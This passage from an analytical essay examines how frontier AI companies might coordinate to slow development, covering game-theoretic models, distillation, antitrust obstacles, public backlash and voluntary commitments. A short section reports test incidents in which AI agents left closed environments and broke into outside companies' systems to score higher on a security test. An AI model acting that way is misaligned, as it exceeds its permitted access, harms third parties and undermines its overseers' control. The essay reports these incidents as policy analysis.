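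Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk drops from 67 to 42 percent for two informed teams and to zero for two uninformed teams. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the model's result on enmity and argues that working together can reduce hostility between companies. If so, joint testing could make the race somewhat safer even where it does not limit anyone's pace.

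The result on information conflicts less with the case for monitoring than it seems to, because the teams in the model choose once and have no agreement whose violations could be detected. It does suggest limiting what inspectors pass on. They could tell every member whether a company has kept to an agreed limit without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough.

### Whether the group will stay small

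Entry by new competitors was one of the main threats to the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied, and distillation makes entry unusually cheap in AI. A follower can train on answers from the leader's model and acquire some of its abilities for much less than they cost to develop. According to Just Security, Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to gain access to American models and then released the resulting models with open weights, so anyone can download, alter and run them. The original developer's monitoring does not cover these models, and users can remove their built-in refusals with inexpensive further training.

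On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The effect of distillation is uncertain. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

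The gap has narrowed. Meserole estimated the American lead at four to six months in 2026, down from 12 to 18 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a smaller change in cyber skills, where open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in 2025 and four to seven months behind by the middle of 2026.

Neither figure shows that the number of leaders is growing. A company can distill another's model only once that model exists, so distillation is much better for catching up than for overtaking. Falling computing requirements have a similar effect. Even at the low end of Barnett's range, where the computing power needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a company with a third of the leader's chips could match today's leader in a year, but the leader can use the same improvements to move ahead. One sponsor of a bill on distillation told Johnson (2026), in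 *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay in front and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The expense keeps newcomers out, but if copying removes the reward for leading, fewer companies could eventually be willing to pay it.

The number of parties an agreement needs therefore depends on what it limits. A pact on the pace of the most advanced research needs the few companies that can do it, while a ban on helping people make biological weapons needs everyone whose models are good enough to help, a group that keeps growing as older capabilities spread. The group needed for a pacing pact also grows over time, because followers catch up while the leaders hold back. In the price model, growing from four members to thirteen raises the required *d* from 0.75 to 0.92.

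The leaders could slow this by releasing new models only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a follower needs access to only one of several comparable models, so each company's caution does little unless the others are careful too. If each of four companies independently has a 70 percent chance of keeping followers out for six months, the chance that all four succeed is only 24 percent.

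In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons because entry barriers are low, civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and compliance is hard to verify. Drawing on earlier work in game theory, he adds that as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint but is just as tempted to defect.

The claim about entry fits AI that companies have already released better than it fits the frontier, where the need for chips and money still excludes almost everyone. Dasdan's main empirical case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands within two years. That shows how fast an arms race can move, but the two armies were already at war, so it is weak evidence about the effect of having many competitors. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its index of coordination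 difficulty depends heavily on the scores it assigns. Its argument is strongest for agreements on use. If a dangerous capability reaches open-weight models within seven months, an agreement among four companies can only delay the danger.

### Why companies cannot simply sign a treaty

Governments can agree by treaty to slow AI development, but companies that make the same agreement may be breaking the law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. Felstead explains that an agreement to limit output is a standard example, and that a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

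Safety may not be much of a defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

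The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back the others' products. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible are also evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

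Companies may respond by making their pact vaguer, which can make cooperation harder to sustain than the legal risk would. Take the two companies from earlier, with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and a lag of two periods, which need a discount factor of 0.71. If the threat of lawsuits lowers *R* to 2.5, the required discount factor rises to 0.79. If they avoid that loss by giving up inspections, and the lag doubles to four periods, it rises to 0.84.

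On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California for alleged antitrust violations. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

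The complaint relies on what the companies said in public. It cites Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). These remarks may not be enough, because since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and rivals who publicly welcome the same essay may not have agreed to anything. But even a weak case gives companies a reason to say less to one another, and public signals are one of the few ways to build trust without a contract.

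### Existing law, guidance or an exemption

Some lawyers think antitrust law already gives the companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with differing degrees of protection. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one member of a panel of antitrust experts suggested that a standard-setting organization could handle safety within current law (the companies are planning an industry standards body). Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that kept competitors out.

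This position is persuasive for sharing test results and warnings, which do not reduce anyone's output, but less so for a binding pause. Even sharing has been limited. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Competitive habits may explain some of that reluctance, but the companies have a strong shared interest in stopping copiers, so the law is probably a real obstacle.

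Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) said in July that they were working on an update. Guidance is quicker to issue than a law and easier to correct. One panelist, who preferred guidance to an exemption, warned that if safety can justify less competition, agencies could start weighing many other social and economic goals against competition.

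Just Security's article, whose authors helped develop the proposed exemption, replies that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so it would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. The September lawsuit, filed a month after the article, is that kind of case. There is also a precedent from 2014, when the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

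The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would extend that approach to AI. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. Companies could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department the risk and the scope of the restriction.

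To use the protection in court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing one of the listed risks. The government could still ask a judge to stop a pact that was likely to increase those risks overall. A pause almost always helps some members commercially, so the "exclusive purpose" test could be hard to pass, and a company would pay much of the cost of a lawsuit before learning whether it had passed. The bill also protects agreements to delay without mentioning penalties for members who break them, so in practice the main lawful punishment would be to start racing again.

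Critics fear that the exemption would still be too generous. The sponsors' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing and dividing up markets among the practices the bill would not allow. However, the bill's text explicitly bans them only in information sharing, and relies on the purpose test to prevent them in agreements to delay.

An earlier version gave officials more discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered for the annual defense bill in June, would have removed companies' protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves that decision to a judge, though the companies would still have to prove their good faith and purpose. This change makes a pact somewhat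 safer for its members, but it could also make it harder for officials to stop one that turns out to be a cartel.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The separate bill has sponsors from both parties, and Google supports it. The Senate version was introduced on July 23 and then went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). The House version is also in committee, according to *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026).

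By autumn, the administration was hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. In October, officials dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

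Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. It would also solve the holdout problem, because no company could refuse to join. But lawmakers would have to agree on the threshold, and in June Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming.

An American exemption would not protect the companies from competition law elsewhere. European regulators might be unsympathetic to a joint slowdown. The European Union's top antitrust official argued in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

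## Allowing for public reaction to deployment

Congress is more likely to grant an antitrust exemption or require a slowdown if voters want it to. Most voters encounter AI through a chatbot on a child's phone, an employer's plan to cut staff or a data center going up outside town, not through the training of frontier models. The way companies deploy AI can therefore help or hurt an agreement that doesn't cover deployment, such as one on testing or the pace of research.

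### From harm to a demand for rules

A backlash usually starts with a loss that people can see, such as a higher electricity bill. Few know which company's servers or models are responsible, so they blame AI companies in general. Neighbors then form groups and find a candidate who promises a law. The process can stop at any point, for instance if the loss is hard to trace or the company compensates people early.

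AI seems likely to produce this kind of politics because the people at risk have little control over the risk beyond voting, protesting or suing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing the danger.

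Political scientists used to stress how policies build their own support, as public pensions did. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* points out that policies sometimes generate a backlash instead. Jacobs and Weaver's *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014) describes three ways this can happen in a democracy.

A policy may impose unexpected losses on people who are organized enough to fight back. Many American states offered tax breaks to attract data centers when few residents had heard of them. Residents who later blamed the data centers for their electricity bills began to oppose the tax breaks, which they had previously ignored.

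Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains, and ambitious politicians take advantage of this. Suppose a data center cuts each household's local taxes by $10 a month and raises its electricity bill by $8. Each household is $2 better off, but if people feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, they will feel $6 worse off. A challenger can then win support by talking only about the electricity bill.

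Finally, dissatisfied people start to consider alternatives that once seemed extreme. Berkowitz reported that by September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, proposals that make a negotiated slowdown look moderate.

The same mechanisms can turn people against cooperation. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September are an early example. Shareholders could become a much larger group of opponents. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was invested in those stocks. If a pacing agreement caused share prices to fall, millions of savers would have a reason to oppose it.

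Opposition of this kind often fails to change policy. Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, studied the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. The number of uninsured people fell by about 9 to 12 million in the first year of its main provisions, yet in March 2015 more Americans opposed the law (47 percent) than favored it (40 percent). Oberlander and Weaver thought its future uncertain but warned that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough to change a policy. The law survived a repeal attempt in 2017, partly because its opponents could not agree on a replacement.

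### European resistance to genetically modified crops

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops followed food safety failures that had nothing to do with them. When mad cow disease broke out in Britain, officials insisted that people could not catch it from meat. By 1996, scientists had linked contaminated beef to some cases of a similar human disease. In 1999, high levels of dioxin turned up in Belgian meat and eggs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), these scandals may have made Europeans much warier of changes in food production. American exporters began shipping GM crops in the same years, without separating them from ordinary ones.

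In 1998, a group of European Union governments began blocking approvals of new GM products, and with minor exceptions the EU approved none until May 2004. The governments said they were waiting for stricter rules on labeling and tracing, but those rules did not satisfy all of them. When ministers agreed on the rules in December 2002, Denmark wanted the freeze to continue until the EU also had rules on environmental liability, according to a chronology by the American trade negotiator's office (USTR), which was a party to the dispute.

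American corn exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before the freeze and fell to less than a tenth of that during it. The EU had already approved one variety of GM corn, but American farmers also grew unapproved varieties, and keeping these separate from other corn was impractical. Farmers who planted only non-GM corn therefore lost the market too. Careful AI developers could suffer in the same way if customers and governments cannot tell them from careless ones.

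The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of 27 applications and that bans in six member countries broke trade rules. The panel did not require the EU to change its system. By April 2010, Canada and Argentina had settled for regular talks, the United States had not retaliated, and the EU had approved only two GM varieties for cultivation in 12 years. Opinio Juris' *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010) describes the dispute as one of the most bitter of the previous two decades. Opinio Juris' *Who Decides and Why?* (2010), a review of Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer's book about the dispute, *When Cooperation Fails*, adds that international institutions had at least prevented a trade war.

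Public support for GM food did not recover either. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, a European Commission report based on a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, found that only 27 percent of people in the EU with an opinion supported GM food. Support had drifted downward since 1996. The report also found that the wider crisis of confidence in technology and regulators had largely passed, so the backlash had lasted longer than the scandals that contributed to it.

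The rules may have helped public opposition to GM crops last. Support was consistently low in the older EU countries with bans, and tended to be among the highest where farmers grew GM crops. A ban may teach people that something is dangerous, but distrustful voters may have demanded the bans, and the survey cannot separate these two explanations.

Europeans' support for genetic modification depended on how it was used. When asked about apples engineered to need less pesticide, 55 percent supported using a gene from a wild apple, but only 33 percent supported using one from another species. Opponents of GM food thought it was unsafe and saw no benefit in it for themselves. By contrast, many people who dislike the AI industry use its products every day. A lasting refusal to buy therefore seems less likely for AI than it was for GM food, and demands for particular limits seem more likely.

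### What Americans objected to in 2026

The clearest sign of a backlash against AI in the United States is opposition to data centers. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed, as Jones reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). A CNBC poll in October, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found 63 percent against a nearby data center and 13 percent in favor. These polls asked different questions, so they do not show a trend. Within a single polling series, however, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

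People who attend local government meetings are even more hostile. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that analysts looked at hundreds of meetings and found that 90 percent of public comments on data centers were negative. That figure exaggerates the general mood, since people who don't mind a project rarely spend an evening talking about it, but it does show who is organizing. In *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026), a Democratic pollster calls the opposition a "bottom up, organic movement", with politicians following their voters. Party leaders would probably find such a movement hard to stop.

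People can oppose a nearby data center without wanting slower AI, and many supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement apparently do. Nearly 55 percent of them told CNBC that companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home.

Fear of losing work is also widespread. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related inequality and unemployment by 2030 at more than 10 percent on average, even with practical safeguards. But pacing would do little for people whose employers can replace them with existing models. They are more likely to want compensation or limits on use.

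Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the backlash may have helped them. In October, 47 percent of people told Politico that they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a data center, though some of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published after the election, asserts that the issue had a "huge impact", but the figure in its title doesn't measure whether that opposition affected people's votes. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. Politicians can conclude from an election that an issue is dangerous to them even if it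 changed few results.

Limits on data centers could also leave American companies in a weaker position to pace. They would slow every American company that needs new computing power, even without a pact among rivals, but they would not slow China. Suppose America starts with nine times China's computing power, as Parrack estimates, and local opposition holds growth in American computing power to 20 percent a year while China's grows by 60 percent. After two years America would have only about five times as much. These growth rates are invented, but slowing only America would leave it with a smaller lead at any rates. Voters could get a slowdown that adds no testing and reduces the lead that a negotiated slowdown depends on.

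### Failures during internal testing

The summer's most alarming incidents happened during tests, not in products on sale. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models entered outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

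These failures happened before release, so rules for deployed products would not have prevented them. The market also gives little protection. Customers may leave a company whose chatbot harms them for a safer rival, but they cannot compare how well two companies contain their experiments. Preventing such accidents requires limits on internal work and someone inside the company to check that the limits are followed.

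The public also depends much more on companies to learn about failed tests than about harmful products. People notice when a product harms them, but a failed test may stay secret unless the company or a victim reports it. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose incidents, the others learn to keep quiet. Violations would then take longer to detect, which could weaken an agreement whose purpose most of the public supports.

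Incidents at several companies are harder to dismiss as one firm's carelessness. They also give the companies a shared problem, much as Three Mile Island did for reactor operators.

### How a backlash can help or hurt an agreement

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. If so, the threat of a harsh law can help sustain a pact much as fear of a catastrophe does, by making racing less profitable.

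The threat of a law encourages companies to cooperate only if restraint makes the law less likely. A company that expects a ban whatever it does has nothing to gain from restraint, and may train its largest models before the ban takes effect. So politicians have to be angry enough to act but willing to hold off, or to write a milder law, if the companies change course.

A frightened legislature may act in a hurry, and governments that do so tend to act separately. In September, with the midterms 51 days away, members of the House were begging its speaker to keep them in session to act on AI. During the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, EU members agreed on common labeling rules, but six of them broke trade rules by banning approved products. The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty, allowed countries to refuse GM crops when the science was uncertain, while WTO rules required them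 to justify restrictions scientifically. The United States never joined the protocol. Public anger over GM crops helped European governments agree on labels, but it also widened the divide between Europe and the United States.

People who distrust the industry can also distrust its attempts at restraint. In the post that accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, David Sacks also suggested that their appeal might be "an election-season psyop". Visible sacrifices may do more to answer such a charge than promises, which will do little. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money, although a company can have other reasons to delay a share sale.

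### Whether a warning shot would bring lasting cooperation

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe put their hopes in a warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to frighten everyone but small enough to recover from. The founding of INPO after Three Mile Island is a precedent.

The incidents of 2026 clearly affected the people running the companies. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first incident he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. But the incidents did not start the movement for a slowdown. Axios traces the pressure to April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws. On June 4, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. An approaching election and anger over data centers also gave politicians reasons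 to act. The incidents are therefore better evidence that an accident can speed up a change already under way than that it can start one.

People also have to agree on what went wrong. Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected its test systems to the internet, and that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Someone who blames the misconfiguration will ask for better isolation, which each company can arrange alone, while someone who blames the models has a stronger case for joint limits on building more capable ones. The same accident can therefore strengthen both sides' existing views.

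Public attention also has to last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs (not the Downs who studied treaties) described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem, demands action, learns what a solution would cost and loses interest. Oberlander and Weaver note that as outsiders lose interest, insiders who benefit from existing policy can often regain control. Slow-moving problems attract less attention at first but may hold it longer. If so, anger about electricity bills could easily outlast alarm about escaped agents, because a new bill arrives every month.

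A frightening incident can have a lasting effect if people use the months after it to build safeguards that don't depend on fear. In the earlier two-company example, suppose the companies have a discount factor of 0.6 and a detection lag of two six-month periods. They can cooperate only if they expect racing to cause each of them accident losses of at least 0.56 per period. An incident raises the expected loss to 1.5, which then halves every six months as the fear fades. The agreement fails after about eight and a half months unless the companies have by then let in inspectors who can detect a violation within one period. With those inspectors, they can keep cooperating even after the fear has gone completely.

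That is hard to do without a proposal prepared in advance. European governments froze GM approvals in 1998 but did not adopt their labeling and tracing rules until 2003, so a temporary freeze served as policy for five years. There were plenty of proposals for AI in 2026. Senators introduced their antitrust bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei's plan followed in September. But companies have the staff and knowledge to write detailed plans quickly, and a suspicious public is least likely to trust a plan that comes from them.

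Rivalry can cancel the effect of even a well-understood accident. An AI system that breaks into other companies' computers is frightening, but it also shows a government what such a system could do to an enemy. In the two-company example, suppose an incident adds 1 to the expected loss whenever either side races, and 2 to the gain from racing alone. *T* rises from 5 to 6 and *P* falls from 1 to 0. Both sides are more afraid, but an agreement is no easier to sustain, because the fraction in the condition for cooperation is 3/6, the same as before.

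Alarming events in nuclear history have not always led to agreement. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 was a clear warning. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy the next year, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did lead to agreements. Within ten months, the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a treaty, under discussion since 1958, that banned nuclear tests except underground. Both measures lasted, but neither limited the number of weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew about tenfold over the next 25 years.

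## Judging cooperation among AI companies

AI companies first made safety promises as a group in July 2023. The four measures that helped in judging older regimes also apply to these promises: how much they demand, who belongs, whether members comply, and what a member would lose by leaving. For nearly three years the companies mostly promised things they were already doing or could easily do. In 2026 they let in outside inspectors and set dates. Two of them also held back models at some disadvantage to themselves, although no agreement required them to.

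### The White House commitments and the Forum

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they'll develop AI responsibly* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models before release, labeling AI-generated pictures and sound, and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model.

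These commitments were shallow. For the first seven companies, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so nobody had to retest or withdraw a product. Some of the promises also suited the companies anyway. Guarding models against theft, for example, is closer to harmony than to cooperation. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies asked for a further meeting about cybersecurity after the president and vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May.

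One promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) led to a new organization. Companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and within a week of the July signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that left would stop receiving the others' warnings, while the only penalty for dropping the White House commitments would be embarrassment. But the loss would be modest, because fear of antitrust law has made members cautious about what they tell one another.

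### Scoring the commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the sixteen signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

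Many of the zeros are more likely due to secrecy than neglect, because the companies had the most to gain from keeping this promise, and describing their defenses would also help thieves. The rubric gives credit only for public evidence, so a company that keeps its strong defenses secret scores the same as a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

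The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had published a long safety report on GPT-4 four months before it signed, so it might have scored well without signing. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that joined an industry code with similar ones that did not, but nearly every large American AI developer signed the White House commitments, leaving few similar companies for comparison. So although the 52 percent is a fair measure of how open the companies were in 2025, it is a poor measure of whether they were cooperating.

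### A promise to stop, with thresholds of the company's choosing

The commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further on paper. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February, stating which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later, and the twenty included several Chinese developers, which have not joined any of the other arrangements described here.

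By the spring of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. So about two in five of the companies that had promised frameworks had missed the only deadline they had accepted, and they suffered no penalty. People also disagreed about what the promises meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety details until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its word, while Google said it had honored its commitments.

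A company's promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold can be less demanding than it sounds, because the company sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. The company can also rewrite its framework, as the two companies with the most detailed frameworks soon did.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to allow itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

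Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a 2023 commitment to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. It retained a promise to delay development, but only if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

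Making restraint depend on what rivals do, as a grim trigger does, is not wrong in principle. But OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release without requiring stronger ones after a careful release. Each company also judges its rivals' safeguards itself, though it can see them only from outside. Several companies with clauses like this could lower their standards one after another, each citing the last, until all their standards were only slightly above those of the least careful developer.

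None of this shows that the agreements of 2023 and 2024 undermined themselves. Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead rivals and governments to adopt similar rules. When too few did, the company concluded that it alone was bearing the disadvantages of restraint. The agreements failed to change the competition among AI companies, and that competition then weakened the companies' promises.

### Testing each other's models

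In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards turned down, and published the results that August. Each found faults in the other's models. On questions designed to tempt a model into making up facts, Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models on most measures, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests.

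When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they cooperated in the strict sense, because each gave a competitor material for unflattering publicity. They gave up little else, since the models were already on sale and neither company revealed what it was building. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The business dispute did not end the cooperation on safety, which is a small point in favor of keeping the two separate.

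### The summer and autumn of 2026

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the signatories did not promise to do so themselves. The list of signatories mattered more than the request. It included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, this can determine whether the players cooperate or race.

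Amodei's essay appeared on September 12 at 10 a.m. in New York. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed working through. Only Altman made a promise that outsiders could check. Huamani and Chan reported that he called the proposal for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit.

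Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's own staff. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money.

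Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Only three weeks after the announcement, they published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Until then, rivals could learn about a company's internal progress mainly from its releases, often months later.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, although METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other developers. Details that would let rivals check METR's reasoning could also help them catch up. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether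 its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what they have to take on trust.

OpenAI took until November 16 to sign agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that they got less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged on September 12. OpenAI said the agreements met its obligations under a later, weaker group promise to the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company can thus use a vaguer group promise to excuse retreating from a stricter one it made alone. Still, METR now works inside two rival companies and can compare them, which neither company could credibly do itself.

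### Why a rival might follow

In his November essay, Amodei describes how one company's good practice spreads to others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. If he is right, responsible practices help a company hire, which gives it a self-interested reason to keep them and its rivals a reason to copy them.

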